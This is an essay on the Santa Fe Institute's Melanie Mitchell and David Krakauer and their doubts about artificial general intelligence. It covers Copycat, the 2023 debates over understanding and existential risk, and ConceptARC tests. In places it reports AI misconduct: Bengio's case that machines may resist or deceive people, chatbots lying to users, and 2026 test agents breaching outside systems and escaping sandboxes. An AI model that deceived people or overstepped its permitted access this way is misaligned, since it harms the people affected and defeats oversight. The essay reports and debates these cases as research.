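# Melanie Mitchell, David Krakauer and the Santa Fe Institute on claims of artificial general intelligence

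## The institute, and Mitchell's work before ChatGPT (1984 to 2021)

The Santa Fe Institute (SFI) is a private, nonprofit research institute in New Mexico that studies complex systems, such as economies, ant colonies, immune systems and brains, in which many interacting parts produce behaviour that no single part directs. Its president, David Krakauer, and one of its professors, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, are among the best-known scientists who doubt that artificial intelligence has reached general intelligence or is about to. Their doubts long predate ChatGPT. Mitchell's go back to a program for making analogies that she worked on in the 1980s, and knowing about that program makes her later criticisms of chatbots easier to follow.

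Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. The companies pursuing it do not agree on a more exact definition. In a 2024 episode of the Santa Fe Institute's podcast, *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 6*, Mitchell noted that Google DeepMind counts only "cognitive" tasks, while OpenAI counts economically valuable ones. She suspected that people would keep adjusting the definition until they had defined AGI into existence. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of it, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made LLMs famous. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for scoring and comparing AI systems.

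### The institute and its two sceptics

George Cowan, a chemist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, founded the Santa Fe Institute (SFI) in 1984 with seven colleagues, most of them also from Los Alamos. They wanted a place for theoretical work outside the usual university departments. SFI has no tenured posts. It has a small resident faculty and roughly a hundred external professors whose main jobs are elsewhere, and it runs summer schools but grants no degrees. Donors pay for most of this, and their contributions can vary widely from year to year. The tax filings on ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute* page show revenue of $51.8 million in 2024, 91 percent of it from contributions, compared with $9.2 million the year before. Spending was about $17 million in both years.

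Krakauer became president of the Santa Fe Institute (SFI) on August 1, 2015. He is an evolutionary theorist with an Oxford doctorate who was on the SFI faculty from 2002 to 2011 and ran the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery before returning. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *David Krakauer* page, he studies "problem-solving matter", from the origin of life to the evolution of intelligence and stupidity. This includes what he calls "exbodiment", the way people extend their intelligence by moving some of it into languages and artifacts.

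Mitchell became interested in AI while teaching mathematics in New York City, when she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked how intelligence can emerge from parts that have none. She tried to contact Hofstadter and got no reply, tried again when they were both in Boston, and finally reached him by telephoning his office at ten in the evening. She became an intern in his group and then his doctoral student at the University of Michigan. When she finished in 1990, AI was so out of favour that she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. According to her *Curriculum Vita*, she directed the Santa Fe Institute's Adaptive Computation Program from 1992 to 1999, returned to the staff from 2000 to 2002, and has been a professor there since 2020, after sixteen years at Portland State University.

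### Copycat

Hofstadter and Mitchell studied analogy, by which they meant recognizing that two different situations share the same underlying structure. They also studied abstraction, the closely related skill of drawing a general concept or rule from particular cases and using it in new ones. To avoid having to model the whole world, they worked with strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, because they see the last letter changing to its successor in the alphabet and apply the same rule to ijk. People tend to overlook more literal answers, such as ijd, on the rule "change the last letter to d", or leaving ijk alone because it has no c.

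Copycat, the subject of Mitchell's dissertation, was a program for solving such problems. Its central component is the Slipnet, a network of concepts with nodes for the 26 letters and for ideas such as "successor", "predecessor", "leftmost", "rightmost" and "opposite". A node's activation rises when its concept is found to be relevant to the problem and then decays. The shorter the link between two nodes, the more easily the program can substitute one concept for the other, which Hofstadter and Mitchell called a slippage. The lengths of the links change during a run. When "opposite" becomes active, the links between opposites get shorter, so one slippage between opposites makes another more likely.

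The strings sit in the Workspace, where descriptions of the problem build up. The program may record, for example, that b follows a, that abc forms a group running up the alphabet, or that the c in abc corresponds to the k in ijk. Codelets build these descriptions without a master routine. Each is a small piece of code with one job, such as checking whether two neighbouring letters are related or proposing a match between two strings. The program draws the next codelet from a pool by a weighted lottery, so that promising lines get most of the effort and unpromising ones still get a little. Codelets also compete, and one may break up a structure that another has built. Active concepts in the Slipnet trigger additional codelets that look for further instances of those concepts. The letters therefore influence which concepts are active, which in turn influences how the program groups the letters.

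The last component is the "temperature", a number from 0 to 100 that measures how badly the current descriptions fit together. At high temperature the program chooses nearly at random. As a coherent picture forms, the temperature falls and the program increasingly favours its strongest structures. The final temperature is also a rough score for the answer, with lower being better.

The design's value is clearer on a harder question: if abc becomes abd, what does xyz become? A run typically begins just as it would for ijk. Codelets find that both strings are consecutive letters in alphabetical order, match c with z because each is rightmost, and produce the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". But z has no successor, because Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately gave Copycat an alphabet that does not wrap around, which rules out xya, the answer many people would give. The temperature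 then rises sharply, structures that had seemed settled become easy to break, and the program tries other descriptions.

Sometimes a codelet then detects that a is the first letter of the alphabet and z is the last, which had not mattered before. If the program matches a with z for that reason, "first" slips to "last". The concept "opposite" is now active, and other concepts slip in the same way. "Rightmost" becomes "leftmost", and "successor" becomes "predecessor", because the program now reads xyz from right to left, going down the alphabet from z, as the mirror image of abc. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is wyz. In other runs, the program can fall back on a literal rule and give xyd, or make only some of these slips and give yyz, replacing the leftmost letter by its successor. Over many runs, xyd was the most common answer and wyz was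 much rarer, but wyz had the lower average temperature. This matches human taste fairly well, since few people find wyz but many who see it think it is the best answer.

Copycat is weak evidence that its approach would work on anything larger than letter strings, because Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote its concepts in by hand and it learned nothing from one problem to the next. Its lasting contribution was a standard for judging systems. Since Copycat, Mitchell has cared less about whether a system gets an answer than about whether it got there through the relevant concept and can redescribe a situation when the first description fails. More than thirty years later, she was testing LLMs on letter-string puzzles.

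### The 2019 book

Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) opens with a 2014 meeting at Google, where Hofstadter told a room of AI engineers that he was terrified. This puzzled the engineers and, at first, Mitchell. His fear was about what AI's success would imply about human minds, and had little to do with machines turning on people. Years earlier, he had played audiences a piece in the style of Chopin written by a computer program, and trained musicians had taken it for real Chopin. If a fairly shallow program could do that, he worried, then AI might succeed by a bag of tricks, and the things he valued most in human minds might be shallow too.

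In most of the book, Mitchell argues that the tricks had not got that far. She borrowed a phrase from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who had wondered when AI would crash "the barrier of meaning", and in 2018 she organised a workshop under that name. On this view, words and images mean something to people because people live in the world and know what things in it do, what causes what, and what others want. The systems of 2019 could label a photograph or translate a sentence without any of that knowledge, and Mitchell took their odd mistakes as evidence that they lacked it. She has since conceded that people use "understand" to mean several different things, and that her workshops reached no consensus on it. This makes the barrier hard to use for forecasting, since nobody can say for certain when a machine has crossed it.

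Near the end of the book, Mitchell considered how far off general human-level AI was. She quoted Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who advised taking your estimate, then doubling, tripling and quadrupling it. She also quoted the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who said it was "really, really far away", and she agreed. She did not believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was "anywhere on the horizon". Her more immediate worry was that people would give too much autonomy to brittle systems. She gave no dates. But if one reads Etzioni's rule as a factor of four, a guess of twenty years becomes eighty, which would put general AI at about 2100. A reader in 2019 could reasonably have taken the book to mean that general AI was many decades away.

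### Four fallacies

Two years later, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) asked why such forecasts are so often too early. AI has gone through "springs" of money and confidence followed by "winters" of disappointment. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year. Mitchell expected the cycle to continue, though in 2024 she said the field was still in "spring or summer". She traced the overconfidence to four mistaken assumptions about intelligence. A reviewer soon replied point by point on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk, in *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*. The reviewer liked the history but rejected much of the argument.

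The first assumption is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so any advance in the first is progress towards the second. Journalists hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as such an advance, and later the language model GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Mitchell repeated the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's joke that this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

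The reviewer granted that the mistake is real, then made two objections. The first was that narrow methods do spread, as when DeepMind went quickly from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero, which mastered several kinds of game. The second was that GPT-3 was already somewhat general. The reviewer put it at 1 percent of general intelligence and chess at 0.001 percent, which places GPT-3 closer to the goal than to chess on a scale of powers of ten. The percentages are invented, as the reviewer more or less admitted. On MuZero, Mitchell and the reviewer are partly making different claims. Mitchell means that a trained system cannot apply what it has learned to a new task, while the reviewer means that engineers can apply a method to new tasks. Mitchell pointed out in 2024 that AlphaGo would have to learn another game from scratch.

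But the reviewer had the stronger case on GPT-3. Mitchell had offered its line of models as another supposed first step, and that line led to systems that write essays and code and solve mathematical problems. By 2024 she was calling ChatGPT "more general than anything we've seen before", though she declined to call it AGI. Her principle still holds, because success at one task is poor evidence of ability at others, but her example was a judgement about the systems of the day that now looks wrong.

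Mitchell next disputed the belief that the same tasks are easy or hard for machines as for people. Researchers at DeepMind had described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". Mitchell asked for whom it was challenging, and offered the psychologist Gary Marcus's counterexample of charades, a party game that children can play and that was then far beyond any AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec had explained this mismatch in the 1980s: perception and movement evolved over a very long time, so people do these things without noticing how complicated they are, while deliberate reasoning is a recent, thin layer on top.

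Here the reviewer agreed, adding that researchers had absorbed the lesson long ago and that it therefore had little bearing on the future of AGI. That seems too quick, since Mitchell could quote Andrew Ng, a leading figure in machine learning, suggesting in 2016 that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person under a second. Her own examples have held up unevenly. She listed complex mathematics among the things that come relatively easily to machines, and the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 fit that well. But she listed holding a conversation among the hardest, and LLMs now do it routinely. Her argument also applies to sceptics, though she did not say so. If people are bad at sensing which of their abilities are complicated, a sceptic's sense of what will be hard for machines deserves no more trust than an enthusiast's sense of what will be easy.

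The third fallacy is the use of what the computer scientist Drew McDermott in 1976 called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer names a routine UNDERSTAND and then half believes that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still find understanding in it. Mitchell found the same habit in IBM's boast that its Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts, and in a DeepMind researcher's account of what AlphaGo "thought" about its chances. The reviewer replied that better reporters would do more good than a new vocabulary, and that specialists can always translate "AlphaGo's goal" into a statement about the mathematical function the program minimises. Mitchell had anticipated this objection and worried that the shorthand also shapes how experts think. The reviewer came close to agreeing with her about AI safety.

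Neither remedy touches what she said about benchmarks, which seems to me the most durable part of the paper.

Tests with names such as "Reading Comprehension Dataset" and "General Language Understanding Evaluation" appear to measure a general ability, and when machines outscored people on tests of this kind, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But a test can contain shortcuts, which are unintended patterns that yield right answers without the ability in question. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen showed this with language models that scored well on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Given "the doctor near the actor danced", the models would wrongly conclude that the actor danced, because they had learned that a sentence usually follows from one containing the same words. Mitchell's later experiments rest on the principle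 that a high score cannot show whether a given model is using a shortcut.

The fourth fallacy, that intelligence is all in the brain, drew the sharpest disagreement. Mitchell's example was a report estimating that a computer doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second could probably match the brain, given the right software. "No body needed!" she commented. She cited research on embodied cognition, which holds that even abstract concepts depend on perception, action and emotion. The reviewer took this as a claim about computation, and replied that if the body contributes to thinking, engineers may need two, ten or a hundred times more computing power, which makes no difference in the long run. That misses her point, which was about where concepts come from. A commenter under the review made a better version of the argument, that a body lets a learner find out about causes by running experiments,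 such as pushing a block and seeing what happens. The commenter also had a better reply to it, that a robot arm or a good simulation could allow the same experiments without being humanlike.

Mitchell has since considerably weakened this claim. In 2024 she allowed that machines might come close to the knowledge people get from acting in the world if they had almost unlimited data and computing power, but she objected that this approach was wasteful and unsustainable.

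Mitchell also drew on embodiment to dispute the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of the danger from superintelligent machines. Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, and gives the example of a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. Mitchell replied that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports a "pure rationality" separable from emotion and culture, and that a machine so capable could hardly lack basic common sense. The reviewer accused her of committing her own third fallacy by reading human traits into a machine, arguing that a paperclip maker would need an accurate picture of the world, including what people want, but would not have to want the same things. The reviewer compared it to a chess program with plenty of computing power whose goal is to protect its pawns regardless of what happens to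 its king.

The reviewer has the stronger case on this point. Mitchell's evidence shows that intelligence, emotion and values are bound together in humans, but extending that claim to every possible mind requires a further argument. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop where she presented the paper as a talk, makes the claim more carefully. It says that dismissing such features as human quirks would be hasty, because any generally intelligent system may need them to some degree. Whether it does is an open question, so this version gives less reassurance about a paperclip-maximizing AI than the paper seemed to offer.

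In the spring of 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Mitchell concluded that machines chiefly lacked common sense. By this she meant the basic knowledge that infants have of space, time, causes, objects and other agents, together with the ability to form abstractions and make analogies, the subject of Copycat. "No one yet knows how to capture such knowledge or abilities in machines," she wrote, and she recommended studying how young children acquire them. She did not claim that machines could never have common sense.

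## The debates of 2023: do language models understand, and does AI threaten humanity?

By the end of 2022, researchers were openly disputing Mitchell's claim that nobody knew how to give machines common sense. Some thought that LLMs were acquiring an understanding of the world from text alone, and others thought this impossible. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) surveyed both camps in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2023. They did not say which camp was right, though they were more sympathetic to the sceptics.

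### Two camps

People who believed that LLMs understand language pointed first to what the models could do. Google's PaLM often equalled or beat people on standard tests of language understanding, and scores had kept rising as companies made the models and their training texts larger. This trend inspired the slogan "Scale is all you need." Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google wrote that the company's LaMDA model understood many concepts "in a very real sense". Some also argued on philosophical grounds that a word gets its meaning from its role in a web of other concepts, so a system that has learned how words relate to one another has learned a good deal of what they mean, even if it has never seen or touched anything.

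The sceptics replied that text teaches the form of language without the meaning. People know what a tickle is because they have felt one, while an LLM can only connect the word to other words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a model that learns only from language would never come close to human intelligence, even if it trained "until the heat death of the universe". On this view, people who see understanding in a chatbot have fallen for the Eliza effect, named after a simple chatbot of the 1960s whose users believed it understood them.

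In 2022 another group asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51 percent agreed and 49 percent disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so those who agreed did not necessarily think any existing model understood language, while those who disagreed were ruling it out for text-only models of any size.

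Mitchell and Krakauer's best evidence against trusting test scores concerned BERT, an earlier Google language model. In one test, BERT had to choose which of two statements was consistent with a short argument. For example, the argument might be that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. This makes sense only if stealing a car is a felony, so the right choice is "Grand theft auto is a felony" rather than "Grand theft auto is not a felony." BERT did nearly as well as people. Then researchers noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to about the level of random guessing.

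That settles the matter for BERT. Mitchell and Krakauer also suggested that much larger models might find correlations subtle enough to let them score almost perfectly on any test without humanlike understanding. This may be true, but it makes the sceptical position very hard to refute, because no test score could then count against it.

### Correlations and concepts

Mitchell and Krakauer argued that people have concepts, or compact mental models of what causes what, and that LLMs lack them. They compared the growth of human understanding to the history of astronomy. Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets by piling circles on circles, Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Each theory was simpler than the one before, and Newton's supplied a cause. Someone with a causal model can work out what would happen if things were different,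 test the idea by acting on it, and explain it to others. An LLM looks more like Ptolemy's system, with billions of adjustable numbers fitted to an enormous amount of text.

Krakauer put it less formally in Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* (2023), answering "Yes and no". He thought LLMs could understand in the sense of coordinating, as two people do when one asks for a spoon and the other passes it. He thought they probably lacked the more demanding kind of understanding that lets a student learn calculus and then use it on a problem the teacher never mentioned. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 are hard to reconcile with that view, at least in mathematics, because proving an open conjecture means using known mathematics on a problem whose solution nobody could have taught.

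His other example has held up better over time. When people are told that a trolley is rolling downhill towards a cat, they picture the scene and ask about the friction or the wheels. Krakauer said that GPT-4 had no such physical model, or at least did not use any that might be implicit in its data. He added that if someone asked GPT-4 what model it was using, it would make one up.

Mitchell and Krakauer reduced the debate to three questions. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in something that only relates words to words? If not, do LLMs build anything like human concepts, and do bigger models build better ones? If they don't, could their correlations still do everything that understanding does for people, or even support reasoning that people cannot follow? If so, they conceded, it might no longer make sense to call the correlations "shortcuts".

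Mitchell and Krakauer suspected that there are several kinds of understanding, each suited to different problems, as species are suited to different environments. LLMs would do best on problems that require huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people on problems with little data but a clear causal mechanism.

Researchers have since looked inside LLMs to answer the second question. One method is to train a simple classifier on a network's internal activity and see whether it can identify, say, a place or a date. Another is to trace which internal features influence which others. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*. Researchers have found signs that models plan and reason in several steps, and also that they rationalise answers after the fact, much as Krakauer had predicted.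 Li and colleagues conclude that LLMs build their own form of understanding from text, as people build theirs through their bodies. But calling it a different form of understanding does not settle whether a particular model understands a particular subject.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, proposed a way to test that. They noted that Mitchell and Krakauer had offered no definition, and complained that arguments about missing "world models" cannot settle the question if the other side denies that a world model is necessary. They define a subject as a set of questions, each with a probability of coming up. Each answer is scored from 0 (ridiculous) to 1. They count a system as understanding the subject if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its chance of giving a ridiculous answer is below some very small threshold.

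To set that threshold, suppose a candidate should have a 95 percent chance of answering 100 questions without giving a ridiculous answer. If *r* is the chance of a ridiculous answer to any one question, then (1 − *r*)<sup>100</sup> must be at least 0.95, so *r* can be at most about 1 in 2,000. Even if an examiner hears no ridiculous answers, it takes nearly 6,000 random questions to be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low. Leyton-Brown and Shoham therefore propose asking for explanations, since a pupil who can explain how to carry digits has in effect answered many sums at once.

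Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that, by this standard, the LLMs of 2024 understood small subjects such as capital cities but failed on larger ones. BERT would also have failed if altered questions had made up a fair share of the exam. They hold that if all of a system's behaviour fits the claim that it understands, there is nothing further to find out. But Mitchell has wanted to know since Copycat whether the relevant concept produced the answer, and no exam of this kind can show that.

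### The Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, Mitchell took part in a public debate in Toronto on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat", meaning a threat of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. She and LeCun argued against it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, argued for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead a call that spring for a pause in AI development. Mitchell had already debated a very similar motion with the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a podcast, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

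The Hub, a Canadian news site, published interviews recorded with all four before they went on stage. Tegmark described three routes to disaster. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that differs from ours and destroy us as a by-product, as people have driven species extinct by clearing rainforest for money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might use an obedient AI to do it. Or companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions might outcompete those that don't, until people are no longer in control or needed.

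Bengio worried that smarter successors to GPT-4 would be dangerous, though he did not think GPT-4 itself was. They might be a few years or a few decades away, but he thought preparing for them would take so long that the difference hardly mattered. He said that an agent with almost any goal does better if it survives and controls its surroundings, so a machine could come to resist or deceive people without anyone having intended it. During the debate he also cited an estimate, from a show of hands at a workshop, of a 10 to 50 percent chance of superhuman AI. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, mistook this for the chance of catastrophe, and Bengio corrected him in the comments.

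LeCun thought making AI safe was an ordinary engineering problem. A week earlier, Taylor (2023) had quoted him in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* calling the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". He told The Hub that worrying about the safety of human-level AI before anyone had designed it was like demanding safe turbojets in 1930. He said engineers would start with weak systems in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could switch them off, and wouldn't build AI if they couldn't make it safe. He also argued that a machine wouldn't want to dominate anyone unless people gave it that drive, since orangutans are intelligent and have no such desire.

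The weak point is the assumption that people would stop in time. Tegmark observed that commercial pressure had already led companies to connect their models to the internet and teach them to write code, both of which cautious researchers had advised against. LeCun also bet that LLMs like ChatGPT would disappear within five years. With about eighteen months left, the leading systems are still based on them.

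Mitchell was on LeCun's side for nearly opposite reasons. He expected people to build and control human-level AI, while she saw no sign of it arriving in the foreseeable future. She told The Hub that current systems are tools with no desires of their own. She blamed some of the fear on bad reporting. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites, and lied to the worker about why. Mitchell found that a person had suggested using a worker and had typed everything in, and that GPT-4 had no web access. Her correction was useful, but it is weak evidence about later systems, because companies have since given their models web access and let them work for hours on their own.

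Misuse was the only route to disaster that seemed plausible to her, and she doubted that AI would give attackers any unique new power to destroy humanity. Drawing on her own field, she said that complex systems can be fragile but are also resilient, and that a society's many layers of institutions and technology protect it against sudden shocks. This argument is reasonable for a single attack but much less reassuring about Tegmark's third route, in which people hand those layers over to machines one decision at a time. Against that route, she relied on her forecast that AI would not become capable enough.

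She also argued that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and disinformation. Whether that distraction is harmful depends on how large the risk of extinction is, which was the question the audience had to judge.

Before the debate, 67 percent of that audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they were open to changing their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt first reported a result of 61 to 39, and the organisers later put it at 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a swing of 3 points and a win for Mitchell and LeCun. In a separate notice, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but a 3-point swing doesn't show that, because people who switched in opposite directions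 would cancel out. Nobody outside Munk Debates knows how many people answered the email, so the swing may mean nothing. Nearly two thirds of those who answered still thought AI was an existential threat.

### Knowing what people want, and caring

Mitchell's boldest argument was that the usual story of an AI catastrophe is incoherent. Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of all the people. In the *New York Times* essay *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) replied that this machine was supposed to exceed every human in general wisdom and social skill, yet lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted that. General intelligence, she wrote, cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement. She also believed that it could not be separated from apparent weaknesses such as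 emotions and biases, though she added "I can't prove it". She forecast that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries", a firmer prediction than any in her book.

Mitchell made the point again in Toronto, saying that a superintelligent AI would obviously not misinterpret our goals. A commenter under von Wendt's post thought Bengio and Tegmark could easily have replied that the AI would understand our goals but not care about them. The LessWrong reviewer of her 2021 paper had made the same objection, and it seems correct. A good con artist has to know what the victim wants, and Russell's machine might know that people would object and go ahead anyway.

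Mitchell made a better argument, about where goals come from, in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (*Quanta Magazine*, December 2022). Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people actually want. She compared it to DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", a command on the machine where she learned to program. If she mistyped something, she could enter DWIM and the computer would guess what she had intended. She wrote that the fear of misaligned superintelligence assumes a machine can become brilliant while it still depends on people to insert a goal. She thought it much more likely that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals as people do, through a social and cultural upbringing.

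If she is right, the machine might well come to share our values, because it learned from us. But it might also develop values nobody chose, and people who cannot insert a goal cannot easily correct one either. Many of those who worry about AI do so in large part because they think nobody knows how to insert a goal reliably. So her argument undermines Russell's example more than it undermines his conclusion.

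In the same column, Mitchell wrote that machines would have to grasp humanlike concepts before anyone could teach them ethics. Truthfulness, for example, sometimes has to give way to privacy or tact. Today's chatbots can discuss such cases at length, so the conceptual part has gone faster than she expected. Their conduct is less dependable. A chatbot that explains very well why lying is wrong may then lie to its user, which is some evidence, on a small scale, of a gap between knowing what is right and caring about it.

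None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely. Another commenter under von Wendt's post accepted that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, but pointed out that this is a claim about what is possible. It does not tell us how often training would produce a dangerous goal, or whether engineers could remove one fairly easily.

### Hofstadter changes his mind

A week after the debate, Mitchell lost Hofstadter as an ally. In her 2019 essay, she had quoted his suggestion in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast, because a mind cannot use the rapid arithmetic going on in its own hardware. She used this to argue that a thinking machine would not keep all of a computer's mechanical powers. Hofstadter was partly right about LLMs. They run on chips that do trillions of calculations a second, yet early ones often failed to multiply two long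 numbers. But an LLM can get around this limit by writing a short program and having the computer run it.

Hofstadter had been a forceful critic of ChatGPT's predecessors. But in a podcast interview that the LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* dates to June 29, 2023, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. He thought AI could conceivably destroy us or merely make us insignificant. He was most surprised that signals in these networks travel in only one direction, from input to output, because he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of that. Copycat ran in a loop between letters and concepts, and he had thought some such loop was essential. An LLM does have a kind of loop, since each word it writes becomes part of its next input.

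Hofstadter kept one of his old objections. According to The Decoder's *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI* (2023), he still thought it "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know only text as perfectly reliable authorities on the world. He had chiefly developed the ideas behind Copycat, had used them to predict what other designs couldn't do, and was badly surprised. His change of mind is therefore evidence against using those ideas that way, though it doesn't prove that LLMs think.

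### Mitchell's view of the risk since 2023

Mitchell did not follow him, and has become more interested in the metaphors people use for AI. Reviewing a book by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield in May 2025, she divided the field into those who see LLMs as intelligent agents and those who see them as "cultural technologies", like writing or libraries. She remarked that it would be strange to say that the Library of Congress understands its books. That July, she devoted her last column for *Science* to "Why AI chatbots lie to us", so she plainly takes their misbehaviour seriously. In September, she answered two recent pieces on AI by the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman in "Magical Thinking on AI".

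Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, gives her current position. She grants that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems. But she thinks their odd and inconsistent mistakes show that any internal models of the world they have are unlike ours, and she still emphasises that an LLM has no body, no self and no desires of its own. In *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"*, Mitchell (2026) told her readers that the journal had chosen the title, though she had suggested "The Nature of AI's Intelligence". The subtitle, "The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs", may therefore not mean that she has moved closer to Bengio's position.

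She argues that the choice of metaphor affects the law. Governments that see AI as a new kind of tool can regulate its uses as they do medical devices or car designs, while those that see it as an agent that may go "rogue" will want stronger measures, such as limits on the computing power used for training. The two approaches may be closer than she suggests. Tegmark's own model for regulation in 2023 was the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Someone who regards AI purely as a tool could demand the same of AI companies.

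In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several leading companies broke into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. People who share Bengio's worry can argue that the agents, whether or not they had desires of their own, pursued their task by harmful means nobody had asked for and escaped the kind of sandbox LeCun had relied on. Mitchell's side can answer that people had set up some of the tests carelessly, and that the agents seem to have been seeking success in the tests rather than power.

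## Testing whether models form abstractions (2023 to 2026)

Experiments can test Mitchell's claim that models lack humanlike abstraction, unlike the claim that AI will destroy humanity. Since 2023 she and her colleagues have given people and models the same small puzzles, similar to Copycat's letter strings. The models have improved so much since then that the main question is now how they get the right answers.

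### Puzzles made of coloured grids

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet designed the puzzles to rely on the grasp of objects, small numbers and simple geometry that people have from early in life, and to require no language.

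In one puzzle of this kind, the first grid of each pair contains several coloured shapes at different heights, and the second grid is the same but without the highest and lowest shapes. A person works out this rule from the pairs and applies it to a new grid. People see the grids as pictures, while models usually get them as rows of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour, such as 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red.

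In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) objected that many ARC puzzles were hard even for people, and that solving one puzzle about counting, for example, did not show that a system could count in other settings. Their ConceptARC has easier puzzles grouped by 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids apiece, for a total of 480 test grids.

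They tested 415 people, not counting 67 who failed the simplest puzzles or wrote nonsense when asked to explain their answers. With three guesses per grid, people solved 91 percent and GPT-4 solved 25 percent. A program that won an ARC competition in 2020 did twice as well as GPT-4. It searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, and its author did not think it brought general intelligence any closer.

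GPT-4 had done poorly partly because of its instructions. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) gave it fuller instructions with a solved example, and its score rose to 33 percent. They also tested a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, since people had seen the puzzles as pictures. On the 48 simplest puzzles, this version scored 25 percent at best, compared with 69 percent for GPT-4 when the puzzles were given as digits and 95 percent for people.

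Scores on the text puzzles later rose. In late 2024 Chollet and his colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC, and it solved 76 percent of the puzzles at a low computing setting and 88 percent at a high one. It was a reasoning model, meaning an LLM trained to write out long intermediate steps before answering. By then, the leading companies were moving away from the kind of model tested in 2023.

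### Strange alphabets

The other line of experiments returned to letter strings. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of a group of university students on most types of these problems, and concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) asked how much of this success came from GPT-3 having seen the ordinary alphabet so often. They invented new alphabets, some with between 2 and 20 letters out of place and some made of symbols, and showed the alphabet with each problem. If b and u swap places, for example, "a u c d" becomes a run of four consecutive letters, and someone who understands the puzzle should have no trouble with it.

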